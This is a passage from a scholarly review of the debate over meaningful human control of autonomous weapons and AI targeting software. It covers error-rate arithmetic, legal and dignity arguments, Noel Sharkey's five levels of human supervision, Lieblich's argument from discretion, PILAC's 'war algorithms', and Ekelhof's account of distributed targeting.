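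In a search of 100 square kilometres for four hours, the munitions meet 8 × 100 × 4 = 3,200 civilian vehicles. Multiplying by 0.001 gives 3.2 expected wrongful engagements.

| Area searched | Duration | Civilian vehicles met | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 4 hours | 3,200 | 3.2 | 96% |
| 25 km² | 4 hours | 800 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 100 km² | 30 minutes | 400 | 0.4 | 33% |
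| 25 km² | 30 minutes | 100 | 0.1 | 10% |

The software is the same in every row, with the same error rate of 0.1 per cent, but the expected number of wrongful engagements is 32 times higher in the first row than in the last. Testing the software alone therefore cannot show whether a commander may lawfully use the weapon.

The last column also assumes that the errors are independent. If the software mistakes one local model of bus for a truck, it may make no errors in one district and a dozen in the next. A munition with one warhead could make at most one wrongful strike, which is why a speaker at the ICRC's meeting listed magazine size among the factors that determine risk.

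If military trucks are spread as evenly as civilian traffic, tighter limits on the search reduce rightful and wrongful strikes by the same proportion. A small area helps mainly because the commander can choose one where the trucks probably are and civilians are few.

The same reasoning applies to the size of an attack. The large search could be divided into 32 small ones, each covering a quarter of the area for half an hour. If the commander approves all 32, the expected total is still 32 × 0.1 = 3.2, so more frequent approval does not save anyone by itself. It helps only if the commander has new information each time and sometimes refuses. Suppose a market causes half of the civilian traffic to pass during four of the searches. A commander who notices this and cancels those four reduces the expected total to 1.6.

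### Whether existing law is enough

Horowitz and Scharre distinguished two views of what meaningful control is for. On one view, it is a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law. On the other, it is an additional rule, so a weapon that could satisfy every existing rule would still be illegal if people lacked control over it. Horowitz and Scharre asked supporters of the second view what problem existing law could not solve.

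Lieutenant Colonel John Stroud-Turp of the British Ministry of Defence told the ICRC's meeting that rigorous national legal reviews were the way to regulate all weapons, present and future. He said these reviews had coped with new technology for almost 40 years. Only about 25 states were known to hold formal reviews, so he suggested that more should. He added that new rules made in advance might hold back research into more precise weapons, automated defences and civilian technology.

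Other participants replied that states review their own weapons, usually in secret, and may interpret the law differently. Article 36 argued that a reviewer needs to know how large an attack may be and how much a commander must know, and that existing law settles neither. This is a good reply to the claim that the law is complete, but it does not show that the new standard would complete it. Article 36 conceded that its four elements do not immediately answer these questions either.

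In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, the legal scholar Crootof (2016) took a position between the two views. Crootof thought the phrase's vagueness was useful because states often agree on a principle first and work out its content later. But Crootof also thought that the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions should be a floor, and that states should reject any definition of control that would increase the risk to soldiers and civilians.

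Crootof gives the example of a commander who can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. A strict test of control might favour the bomber, because its pilot can look at the target and turn back. But the guided munition may be safer for civilians because its accuracy means less force is needed, and it also keeps the attacker's own troops at a distance.

The floor works if control is valuable only for the harm it prevents. Human Rights Watch and IHRC would not accept that, since they hold that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity even when the machine makes fewer mistakes. The part of the floor that protects soldiers is also hard to reconcile with disarmament law, because members of the Mine Ban Treaty gave up a weapon that can protect soldiers in order to protect civilians.

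Crootof's criticism of the argument from accountability is harder to answer. Suppose that a trained operator makes an informed decision to deploy a well-tested weapon, and the weapon does something unforeseen that amounts to a serious violation of the laws of war. It is clear who was in control, but nobody acted wilfully, so in Crootof's view nobody is guilty of a war crime. Crootof therefore proposes "war torts", for which states would have to compensate the victims. At the ICRC's meeting, the lawyer Paola Gaeta thought the gap somewhat narrower, because one standard for wilful killing is met if an operator knowingly accepted the risk of an attack on civilians. That standard would not cover an accident that nobody foresaw.

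### A person who approves the software's targets

These specifications were written for autonomous weapons, but they can also be applied to decision-support systems. Suppose an officer at a headquarters receives a list of buildings that software elsewhere has compiled from intercepted calls, drone video and other data. The officer approves one building, and a pilot bombs it.

An officer who sees only an address and a score lacks meaningful control under every specification that requires information, and under Article 36's second premise, about the uninformed person at the button. Crootof calls such a person a "human rubber stamp", who will probably also take the blame.

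The difficult case is an officer who reads the same software's summary of the evidence and finds it convincing. The robot arms control committee's conditions would exclude this, since reading a summary does not give the officer full awareness. Horowitz and Scharre might allow it. Their fighter pilot also depends entirely on machines for information, and they accept that people may rely on others' decisions, provided they do not trust them blindly. But they add that responsibility for those earlier decisions lies with the people who made them, and when software has picked the building, there may be no such person.

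Article 36 allows the information to come from "wider human and technological systems", as long as it comes together in somebody's informed judgement. Its 2013 list was stricter on this point, requiring information on why any specific object "has been suggested as a target". The 2016 elements omit those words. The demand for transparent technology could replace them, but only if "technology" includes the software that made the target list, not just the bomb.

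Roff and Moyes come closest to including networked AI. A note in their paper defines "machine" to cover software systems, and they want users to be able to question a system about its goals and reasoning. They also warn that over-confidence in a system can bias human judgement, which is now known as automation bias. On their account, an officer approving an attack on a building from a target list should be able to find out why the building is on the list. If the officer is approving a week's targets for a whole campaign, they would also require someone closer to the fighting to judge each attack again.

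Human Rights Watch and IHRC want people to control whom a weapon targets, and that requirement might cover the officer's role. The ban they propose would not cover it, because the bomb and the aircraft are not autonomous.

Of these sets of conditions, only the robot arms control committee's expressly requires enough time to deliberate. For Article 36 and for Roff and Moyes, "timely" means that the person acts while the information is still current, so an officer who approves each building after ten seconds could easily meet that requirement.

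Several passages from these years cover more than the weapon itself. In a footnote, Horowitz and Scharre count the "targeting process" and communications links as parts of a weapon system, even when they are spread over several platforms. Taken literally, this means the software that makes target lists would be part of the weapon and subject to their requirements for testing and training. At the ICRC's meeting, Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR warned that connected systems, each increasingly autonomous, might weaken human control further when they work together.

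Merel Ekelhof, then at VU University Amsterdam, went furthest at that meeting, arguing that much of the debate ignored the military targeting process. Nobody can intervene once a Harpy has been launched, but in her view people still control it, because they have already set the aims, gathered the intelligence, developed the targets and limited the area and time of the search.

This defence of existing weapons works only while people do the earlier targeting work. Ekelhof recognised this and warned against letting machines dominate the targeting process, however distant that might seem. She described the danger of a weapon that develops its own objectives and target lists. Software that produces a target list for a person could take over much of the same work without being a weapon.

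## The 2016 volume and its focus on the decision to kill

*Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bhuta, Beck and colleagues, 2016) collects 15 chapters by 20 authors, mostly lawyers but also computer scientists, philosophers and sociologists. Its editors were five academic lawyers, Nehal Bhuta, Susanne Beck, Robin Geiß, Hin-Yan Liu and Claus Kreß, who prepared it while diplomats in Geneva were discussing what meaningful control required. The book grew out of a workshop at the European University Institute, near Florence, on 24 and 25 April 2014, about three weeks before the CCW's first meeting of experts. It has seven parts, with an introduction and a conclusion framing five parts on the meaning of autonomy, human dignity, risk and legal compliance, collective responsibility, and individual responsibility.

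Bhuta and colleagues described autonomous weapons as "a phenomenon which does not yet exist", though many people claimed it was emerging. This was already untrue under the American definition, which covers the Harpy and naval guns in automatic mode. It was true only of more capable machines that could tell fighters from civilians in a crowded street. Much of the book's argument is therefore about what would still be wrong with such a machine if it worked.

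### Heyns and the absent human

The first chapter is by Christof Heyns, who had called for moratoria on these weapons in 2013 as a UN special rapporteur. Heyns (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, describes a growing distance between people and the force they use. For most of history, people who used force were physically present and made the decision themselves. Armed drones let them be physically absent, but a person still made the decision from afar. With autonomous weapons, people would be "psychologically absent" too, because computers would determine when to use force and against whom. Heyns was worried about force that injures or kills, in policing as well as war.

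In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2018) sets out Heyns's four reasons. Two concern the right to life. Machines would still make errors, and nobody would be accountable for them. Killing would also become arbitrary, since no human would have deliberated about it. The other two concern dignity. A person targeted by a machine is only "an object that has to be destroyed" and cannot appeal to an enemy's humanity. The people in whose name the machine kills also lose dignity, because they no longer make the moral decision themselves.

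A year later, *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns, 2017) considered the hardest case for this view, in which fully autonomous weapons clearly surpass humans at targeting and could save many lives. Heyns argued that the rights to life and dignity would still forbid full autonomy. The argument therefore does not depend on how well the weapons perform, but its supporters must accept that some people may die whom the machines would have spared.

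Heyns's account has no stage between the drone, whose crew decides whether to kill, and the autonomous weapon, which involves no human decision. An officer who approves a strike on a building that software has picked belongs somewhere between the two. The officer decides, but a computer has largely determined whom the decision affects. Like the targets of an autonomous weapon, the people in the building cannot appeal to anyone's humanity, but the same is true of the victims of ordinary artillery.

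### Birnbacher's doubts

Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, explains why dignity is so attractive in diplomacy. Since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, it has allowed governments with opposed ideologies to agree, because each can interpret it differently. It also meets a wish for one principle above all political disputes.

The same openness makes dignity hard to use in argument. Amanda Sharkey reports that Birnbacher, a philosopher at Düsseldorf, complained of "inflationary" uses of the word. Some people apply it to the human species, although only individuals have dignity in the relevant sense. Others treat every immoral act as a violation of dignity, or use the word just to express revulsion. Birnbacher tied dignity to a short list of individual rights, each covering only a minimum: not to suffer severe humiliation, to have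 some freedom of action, to receive help in severe need, to have a bearable quality of life, and not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends.

Birnbacher then asked whose rights an autonomous weapon might violate. Soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out (conscripts often cannot), so the most likely victims are civilians. Birnbacher did not accept that being killed by a machine's decision is demeaning in itself. But civilians living under such weapons might suffer intense dread, because the weapons are unpredictable and inscrutable, cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters, and usually belong to only one side. Such mental pain could violate dignity in the way torture does.

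This places the wrong in the lives of people who may never be attacked, rather than in the moment of decision. It also weakens the case for treating autonomous weapons as special, because remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, a later article from Loyola University New Orleans, argues that supporters of a ban need a property that is common to all autonomous weapons, unique to them, and always inconsistent with dignity. They have struggled to agree on one. The lack of a human decision about the victim looks like the best candidate, but Birnbacher denied that it is always inconsistent with dignity. Causing dread may well be inconsistent with dignity, but other weapons also do it.

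Amanda Sharkey thought one of Birnbacher's complaints contentious. Each killing delegated to a machine may violate the dignity of the person killed, so the argument from dignity need not mention the human species. Sharkey nevertheless concluded that autonomous weapons are not the only threat to dignity and that their opponents should not rely on arguments about dignity alone.

### Sharkey's five levels of control

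Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, replaced the question of whether a machine is autonomous with a scale of human supervision. In *Staying in the loop*, Sharkey (2016) argued that armed forces should combine the best of human and computer abilities, and that psychology shows what kind of control this requires. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) restated the scale for the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts and judged each level.

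| Level | Who does what | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable only if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
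| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

The verdicts rely on a distinction between two kinds of thinking. Automatic thinking is fast and effortless, and is enough for riding a bicycle. Deliberative thinking is slow and needs attention and memory, so stress or time pressure easily disrupts it. Automatic thinking starts first, and a person needs spare attention to override it.

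Noel Sharkey listed four features of automatic thinking that make it dangerous for choosing targets. Operators who think this way suppress doubt, so an ambiguous figure simply looks like an enemy. They invent causes and intentions, and may mistake rakes being loaded onto a truck for rifles. They tend to believe what they are told, which produces automation bias when the information comes from a computer. They also ignore missing evidence, so a man firing a rifle looks hostile until someone looks around and notices the wolf attacking his goats.

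These features explain why Noel Sharkey drew the line between levels 2 and 3. A person choosing from a list has to compare targets, whereas a person given a single recommendation only has to agree. Even a list is risky if the program ranks it, because a hurried person tends to take the first item. Level 4 is worse than level 3 because the attack goes ahead if the person does nothing, which reverses the law's presumption in favour of civilians. Sharkey's example of level 4 was the Patriot system, whose attacks on allied aircraft in 2003 killed three airmen.

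The main experimental evidence against level 3 came from the engineer M. L. Cummings's 2006 study of an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate.

This result shows that people often fail to catch a computer's mistakes, but not that they make more mistakes in total than they would alone. If unaided operators judged 80 of 100 targets correctly and the software judged 95 correctly, operators who accepted all of the software's judgments would make 5 errors instead of 20. Someone interested only in the number of errors would then choose level 3. The better argument against level 3 is that merely accepting the software's judgments hardly satisfies the legal duty to verify targets.

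Noel Sharkey's scale covers decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. An officer who receives one building to approve is at level 3, and an officer who chooses from a list is at level 2, even if the bomb isn't autonomous. The scale is clearer about the officer than most of the specifications from the same years. Reading the software's summary and finding it convincing isn't enough unless the officer has real alternatives and time to think.

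The standard for the officer is also very demanding. Noel Sharkey's description of level 1 repeats the robot arms control committee's 2014 conditions almost word for word, including full awareness of the target area. The 2018 guidelines list the same conditions as necessary for any meaningful control. Level 2 could therefore count as meaningful control only if the person choosing from the list knew as much as someone at level 1. Horowitz and Scharre's complaint that hardly any weapon in history meets the conditions applies here too.

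Noel Sharkey's scale describes one person facing one program, but a real strike may involve several of each. For example, analysts might approve a building that one program proposes, a commander might then pick it from a list of 20, and a pilot might watch it on video for ten minutes before deciding to release the bomb. The analysts work at level 3, the commander at level 2 and the pilot perhaps at level 1. The scale gives no rule for combining these levels. Counting only the pilot would make the attack look ideal, although the pilot may know nothing about why the building is on the list.

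Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) later adopted the five levels, slightly modified, in proposed rules that would match the level of control to the mission, the place and the weapon's tasks.

### The duty to exercise discretion

In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, the international lawyers Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) sought a different explanation of why machines should not decide to kill, because neither side of the existing debate satisfied them. Consequentialists judge the weapons by their results and see no reason to ban one that protects civilians well. Deontologists believe some acts are wrong whatever their results, and would prohibit even a machine that obeyed the law.

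Eliav Lieblich took the argument to the CCW's experts in April 2016 in a talk titled *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*. Lieblich (2016) said that doubts about what machines can do will always meet a more optimistic prediction. Lieblich also argued that deontologists must prefer more deaths to fewer just because a machine is involved, and that they take ideas such as due process from peacetime law without showing that these apply in war.

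Lieblich and Benvenisti tried to show that the basic rules of administrative law, which controls how officials use their power, apply in war. Older law treated war as a struggle between whole peoples, and under the Lieber Code, the American army's rules of 1863, enemy citizens were expected to share its hardships. Lieblich argued that most wars are now fought by advanced armies against armed groups in failing states. Civilians there often have no government able to protect them, and the attacking army decides their fate. The army is in effect governing them, so it should follow the basic rules of administrative law.

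One of those rules forbids officials to bind their discretion in advance. They must consider each case, partly out of respect for the person affected and partly because nobody can foresee every situation. Lieblich saw a similar idea in the duty under Additional Protocol I to take "constant care" to spare civilians, which he read as requiring judgement up to the moment someone pulls the trigger.

An autonomous weapon follows algorithms that people wrote earlier. Lieblich held that it cannot exercise discretion unless it is capable of metacognition, or reflecting on its own thinking. On this view, a state that uses such a weapon has decided before the case arises, which makes the killing arbitrary even if the result is good.

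Lieblich answered several objections:

- Programmers may be said to exercise discretion when they write the code. Lieblich replied that this is the very problem, because they do so before the situation exists.
- A commander exercises discretion at launch. But a commander probably cannot predict what a sophisticated weapon will do, and a weapon simple enough to predict exactly could not meet the law's complex standards.
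- Engineers could make the weapon freeze in situations too complex for it. But recognising that a situation is complex already takes discretion.
- Nobody can call back a bullet either. Lieblich answered that circumstances hardly ever change while a bullet is in the air, but may change a great deal while an autonomous weapon searches.
- Landmines also wait a long time for their victims. Lieblich thought this counted against landmines, and added that a commander knows a mine is stupid but may trust a weapon that seems clever.

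The reply about the commander is the weakest, because the law's standards are more complex in some settings than in others. In an empty desert, a commander may be able to foresee enough, and a simple weapon may be good enough. Lieblich answered that such battlefields are now rare and that even there somebody has to judge whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering. His answer is strong for weapons that target people but weaker for weapons that target missiles.

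The argument also depends on technology more than it first appears to. Lieblich criticised others for exchanging speculation about future machines, yet the ban would apply only "as long as" machines lacked true discretion. An optimist about the technology can therefore answer this argument in the same way as the older ones. *Programmed to Obey* (2025), an article in a Columbia law journal, avoids some of this difficulty. It starts from the point that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but do not oblige them to. It argues that a soldier's capacity to hold fire when the law would allow a killing matters even if machines follow the rules better than people do.

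The comparison with government is most persuasive for an army operating among civilians in a weak state, and less so when two armies of similar strength fight each other. Lieblich conceded that the older, collective view of war may have been tenable when most wars were between such evenly matched armies, and argued only tentatively that states owe similar duties to enemy soldiers.

Lieblich's argument from administrative law could have extended well beyond autonomous weapons. An officer who approves whatever the software recommends has also stopped considering individual cases, and by Lieblich's reasoning has bound the state's discretion just as a machine would. But Lieblich concludes only that human beings should "make final targeting decisions when human lives are affected", and the officer does make the final decision. The same limit appears in one of Lieblich's own examples, a 1995 European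 data protection directive that gave people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company or ministry could try to avoid that rule by having an employee sign each decision.

### Consequences, and whether a ban is the answer

In *On banning autonomous weapons systems*, Guglielmo Tamburrini (2016), a philosopher of science at Naples, uses the common definition of autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets. He calls this ability "task autonomy". It is unrelated to the personal autonomy that philosophers usually discuss, so a weapon can have it without having a will of its own.

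Tamburrini made separate cases for a moratorium and for a ban. For the moratorium, he argued that neither existing nor foreseeable robots could meet the requirements of distinction and proportionality, which was reason enough to suspend development, production and use until the technology matured. He also argued that commanders had a duty to refuse such weapons while the risk of breaking the law remained too high. He added that military experts had misled the public by failing to separate what research might soon deliver from its distant goals.

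A moratorium on these grounds would end once the machines were good enough. A permanent ban therefore needed a justification that would outlast technical progress, and Tamburrini found one in the consequences of owning the weapons. His argument depends on a distinction between "narrow" and "wide" consequences, which Amanda Sharkey explains. Narrow consequences occur on the battlefield, where more accurate weapons might kill fewer people. Wide consequences include the effects on peace. A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers has less reason to avoid war. Swarms of autonomous weapons might also destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before it could retaliate, which would weaken deterrence and make a first strike more tempting.

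A weapon could reduce civilian deaths in each war but increase the total by making wars more frequent. If it halved the number of civilians killed in each war but tripled the number of wars, civilian deaths would rise by half. These figures are only an illustration, and nobody can measure such effects before states have the weapons. Tamburrini was therefore right to conclude only that the weapons are "potentially more threatening to global security than many other conventional weapons".

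The wide argument does not depend on who makes the final decision. Remotely piloted drones also keep soldiers away from danger, and software that produced targets quickly enough might help a government strike first even if an officer approved every one. The argument is therefore more relevant to networks of sensors and software than the argument from dignity is, but it is harder to use in support of a ban on autonomous weapons alone, because other military technology has some of the same effects.

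Two chapters in the part on risk and compliance started from military policy. Dan Saxon wrote about how to interpret the Pentagon's requirement of "appropriate" human judgment. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor in Texas, thought armed forces would inevitably take "the man out of the loop" and wrote about how to manage this. If Corn was right, a rule that reserved the final decision for a person would protect something armed forces were going to give up anyway, and people would have to exercise control earlier.

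### Responsibility and risk

Crootof writes about violations that nobody intended, a problem other writers call a "responsibility gap". IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* describes the usual example, in which an officer authorises the use of a weapon and the weapon then does something that would almost certainly be a crime if a soldier had done it.

The volume has several chapters on this subject. Giovanni Sartor and Andrea Omicini wrote about the autonomy of technological systems and the responsibilities of those who use them, and Neha Jain wrote about new frameworks for individual responsibility. In *Refining responsibility*, Liu (2016) distinguished two types of responsibility issue that autonomous weapons raise.

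The usual example depends on a single moment of decision, when one officer authorises the use of one weapon for one act. But responsibility need not rest on one decision. After an air crash, investigators look at the manufacturer, the airline and the maintenance crew as well as the pilot. They could do the same after a strike on the wrong building, when the analysts relied on the software, the commander on the analysts and the pilot on the commander. A human took part at every stage, yet each may have acted reasonably on the information they were given. Requiring a person to make the final decision would not solve this, and might leave the pilot blamed for errors made weeks before.

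*Autonomy and uncertainty* (Bhuta and Pantazopoulos, 2016), the chapter on risk, directly criticises the focus on the decision to kill. It calls a weapon that can identify, track and fire on a target by itself while obeying all the laws of war "a fantastic ideal type". Under that definition, the only remaining question is whether such a machine somehow offends human dignity, and reasonable people can be expected to disagree about that.

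Lawyers who accept the definition have little to contribute, because they can only answer that the weapon is lawful if its engineers' claims are true. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos thought it more urgent to ask first whether international law sets standards for how states design, test, verify and authorise these weapons. They suspected that the deeper legal problems might be found there.

They distinguished three kinds of uncertainty. People disagree about what autonomy means, nobody knows when or how the weapons will develop, and nobody can be sure how computer systems will behave in disordered, fast-changing surroundings. They turned for guidance to international environmental law, which often regulates activities before anyone knows how much harm they will do. They proposed that states could already consider its principles when reviewing new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I.

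This proposal would move much of the legal work to a stage long before any attack, and the argument does not depend on who presses the button. But a review under Article 36 still begins with a weapon, or a means or method of warfare. A state that regards its target-finding software as ordinary office equipment might never review it. The proposal also depends on formal reviews, which apparently few states held.

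### What the editors left open

In *Present futures*, the book's conclusion, Bhuta, Beck and Geiß (2016) called autonomous weapons "an as-yet unrealized future potentiality" and their definition an open question. They thought people who debate an uncertain future also help to shape it, since a prediction can make an outcome seem desirable, frightening or normal. For the same reason, they thought an argument about future machines is also an argument about what is distinctively human in activities such as war.

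The editors took a firmer position on dignity than Birnbacher did. Amanda Sharkey reports that they found a "principle of human dignity" in human rights law and the laws of war. They cited the Martens clause, which protects people in war under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. In their view, letting machines make life-or-death decisions would compromise the value of each individual as a subject of law.

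The conclusion also quotes a warning that visions of the future can be dangerous because they "draw attention away from other possibilities". The editors were writing about research and development, but the warning also applies to their own premise. Readers who think of autonomous weapons as machines that do not exist yet have less reason to examine software that already helps people choose targets.

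Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon and Article 36 had all defined the problem by the absence of a human from selecting and attacking targets before the workshop in 2014, but the book gave this focus much of its academic form. Lieblich presented its argument from discretion to diplomats a few months before the book came out, and Noel Sharkey presented its five levels in Geneva in 2018. The philosopher John Danaher reviewed the book in an ethics journal in 2017, and the Oxford researcher Ulrike Franke reviewed it in the journal of the Association for Politics and the Life Sciences in 2018.

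The arguments by Heyns and by Lieblich and Benvenisti depend more on the final decision than any others in the volume. Noel Sharkey also focused on the person about to attack, but he included people who merely approve a computer's choice. Birnbacher, Tamburrini, and Bhuta and Pantazopoulos made arguments that would still largely apply if a person approved every strike. It is therefore wrong to say that the whole book reduced the problem to one machine and one moment, although the opening chapter and the editors' views on dignity make the mistake understandable.

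Bhuta has continued to emphasise what states do before an attack. According to Edinburgh Law School's summary of a later radio interview about AI in warfare, Bhuta said that the conduct of hostilities needs "not a new set of rules" but a commitment from states on how they will make the existing rules effective when they create and use such systems. Bhuta also suggested that a treaty could help settle who is responsible when AI-enabled systems break the law.

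Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, and Jutta Weber, a sociologist of media, made the volume's most direct challenge to the idea of a machine that decides alone. They wrote about the autonomy of humans and machines together. Liu, one of the editors, also changed approach later and joined the researchers in Copenhagen who named networked AI.

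## 2016 to 2019: the objection that networked AI is left out

Before the volume came out, Lucy Suchman spoke to diplomats about humans and machines acting together. She was on a panel about a working definition of autonomous weapons at the CCW's third meeting of experts, on 12 April 2016. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman (2016) argued that acting lawfully without direction in war requires situational awareness, meaning an understanding of the surroundings good enough to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. She applied this condition to humans, to machines and to "complex human-machine systems", in which people and equipment jointly have or lack this awareness.

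In *Human–machine autonomies*, a chapter of the volume that Cambridge University Press put online on 5 August 2016, Weber and Suchman (2016) set out to strengthen the arguments against automating weapons by "expanding the frame or unit of analysis". The unit of analysis is the thing a researcher is trying to explain. If it is a robot, the question is whether the robot's software can tell a fighter from a civilian. Expanding the unit to include the people who labelled the training images, chose the sensors, wrote the rules of engagement and watched the screen changes the question to how they and the machine together came to treat a particular man as a fighter. If he was not a fighter, the mistake might trace back to a label that somebody gave a training image years before the war.

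Weber and Suchman approached this through the history of the word "autonomy" in artificial intelligence. They traced it from early cybernetics, the mid-century study of feedback and control in animals and machines, to behaviour-based robotics, in which a robot reacts to its surroundings instead of following a central plan. They also described military automation as the product of "world-making practices" in which people urgently need to intervene, not as an inevitable advance that outsiders can only watch. On this view, objecting to how research is funded may be as useful as objecting to how weapons are used in battle.

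The wider frame therefore supported the campaigners' case, but people who later used the same idea did not always share the campaigners' purpose. Weber and Suchman also defined lethal autonomous weapons in a fairly ordinary way, as weapons that automate both the identification of targets and the opening of fire in ways that rule out deliberate human intervention. Their unit of analysis includes an officer who approves a program's targets, but their definition excludes that arrangement. Suchman has since widened the frame further, and her chapter in *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) extends meaningful human control beyond military operations to democratic government.

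### War algorithms

The same month, Dustin Lewis, Gabriella Blum and Naz Modirzadeh published *War-Algorithm Accountability* for PILAC, Harvard Law School's programme on international law and armed conflict. Their complaint was blunter than Weber and Suchman's. They wrote that the term "autonomous weapon system", however anyone defines it, "narrows the discourse to weapons" and leaves out everything else the same technology can do.

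"War-Algorithm Accountability" (2016) shifted the focus from autonomous weapons to war algorithms. It defined a war algorithm as any algorithm that is written in computer code, put into effect through a constructed system, and able to operate in relation to armed conflict. A constructed system might be a gun turret, a missile or a crewed vehicle. Because the definition does not mention targets or force, it covers missile guidance software as well as software used to guard detainees, move supplies or help deliver medical care.

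PILAC gave two reasons for this broad scope. Armed forces use algorithms for functions other than attack, and some of those functions may need rules too. The technology is also modular, so a rule about weapons alone could fail. Engineers can put a program that recognises trucks in video into a reconnaissance drone this year and a missile next year. A rule that applies only to the missile takes effect after they have finished its key component, the recognition program.

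The forum made the narrowing worse, because the CCW is a treaty about weapons. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board had just named five hard problems that it wanted researchers to solve quickly. One was autonomous swarms, which are easily thought of as weapons. Another was software that would continuously plan and replan air operations, analysing reconnaissance, generating options and allocating aircraft faster than an enemy could react. This software would influence nearly every strike in a campaign, even if it fired nothing itself.

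The report's main concern was who should answer for the design, development and use of war algorithms. It adapted a scheme that a committee of the International Law Association had devised for international organisations, and described three routes:

- *State responsibility* applies when an act or omission involving a war algorithm breaks a rule of international law. A lawyer has to identify the rule and the breach, attribute the breach to a state, consider any excuse and settle the remedy.
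- *Individual responsibility* applies to international crimes, such as war crimes, and leads to a conviction and a sentence.
- *Scrutiny governance* covers monitoring and regulation by people inside or outside the organisation, whether or not anyone turns out to be liable. It includes independent monitors, codes of conduct, self-regulation by engineers and designs that make an algorithm easy to audit.

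PILAC thought the first two routes vital but observed that states and individuals rarely face either in practice. It also asked whether criminal law, which assigns guilt to individuals, could deal with learning systems and "distributed control". Its 2016 report therefore already included the idea that responsibility might be spread too thinly for a court to assign, but gave it less emphasis than the restriction to weapons.

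The definition's obvious weakness is its breadth. No state would ban every algorithm capable of operating in relation to armed conflict, since that might include a program for scheduling ambulances. The Harvard lawyers did not ask for such a ban, and a broad category does less harm in a scheme for accountability, because an auditor can examine an ambulance schedule lightly and a target list closely. But the definition doesn't show which algorithms need closer examination. Much of the report's legal discussion also still dealt with autonomous weapons, because states and scholars had written mostly about those.

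### What the pilot does not see

Merel Ekelhof told the ICRC's meeting in March 2016 that the debate ignored the targeting process. For a study that the Dutch defence and foreign ministries had commissioned, she attended targeting courses and wargames and talked to more than 50 practitioners, including intelligence officers, pilots and legal advisers. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018), published that summer in the *Naval War College Review*, argued that people outside the armed forces picture targeting as a single act on the battlefield, while Western armies treat it as a long cycle of decisions.

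The best example is target selection, which in a NATO operation begins before the targeting cycle. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves broad sets of targets and passes them to the commander. Staff then narrow those sets to a prioritised list. In Ekelhof's view, selection therefore happens in several phases and need not be directly connected to using a weapon. A target may go onto the list before anyone has considered which weapon to use, or whether to use one at all.

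Ekelhof estimated that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. They also seemed to be getting artificial intelligence first, because they had more data than they could read and commanders wanted answers sooner. She concluded that the debate should move from autonomous weapons to "autonomous targeting". She thought that better information might give commanders more control, but that badly considered changes to the way people and software work together could cause an unacceptable loss of it.

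She illustrated the argument with a case published on the ICRC's law and policy blog on 15 August 2018. *Autonomous weapons* (2018) follows an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and thick cloud, with bombs that steer themselves to a set of coordinates by satellite. Before take-off the pilot receives a package containing a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, an estimate of harm to civilians, a weapons recommendation and a weather forecast.

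Doctrine divides the flight into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. To find the compound, the pilot flies to an area from which the bombs can reach it. Cloud hides the compound, so the pilot has to trust the aircraft's systems and the staff who validated the target to fix its identity. Tracking is trivial because the compound does not move. Lawyers, intelligence staff and the commander have already dealt with the legal questions, and the pilot may not need further permission where the risk to civilians is low. The aircraft's computer suggests the best moment to release the bombs, and the pilot presses a switch. The assessment may also depend on other people, because the pilot may still be unable to see anything.

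The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or carries out a legal analysis. This is uncomfortably close to Article 36's example, which Ekelhof quoted, of a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it. One could say that the pilot lacks meaningful control, or that reading the package and knowing what the bombs will do to a known target gives the pilot that control. Ekelhof thought this dispute was probably about the wrong question, and that it was better to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions. She called what she saw "distributed control", spread over many people, and sometimes technologies, in different phases.

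Ekelhof's case, like the examples in Horowitz and Scharre's primer, is strong evidence against judging human control by the pilot alone, because a large part of ordinary air warfare would fail that test. But if software had developed the target and an analyst had accepted it in a few seconds, the pilot would have received much the same package, flown the same route, and had no way to tell the difference from the cockpit.

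Describing how armies distribute control also does not establish how much control is enough. Ekelhof accepted this and still gave meaningful human control a role in setting that threshold, provided that people applied it to the whole process. She developed the argument in a journal article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof, 2019), and in a thesis, *The Distributed Conduct of War*, for which the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam awarded her a doctorate on 20 December 2019.

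The same facts can support autonomous weapons. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, had already concluded that in many situations armed forces could lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, provided that the state follows steps like NATO's and people still make the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapon. If the earlier phases provide most of the control, a machine can more safely carry out the last one. Weber and Suchman wanted a wider frame in order to oppose automation, but Roorda's argument shows that this frame alone does not settle whether to automate.

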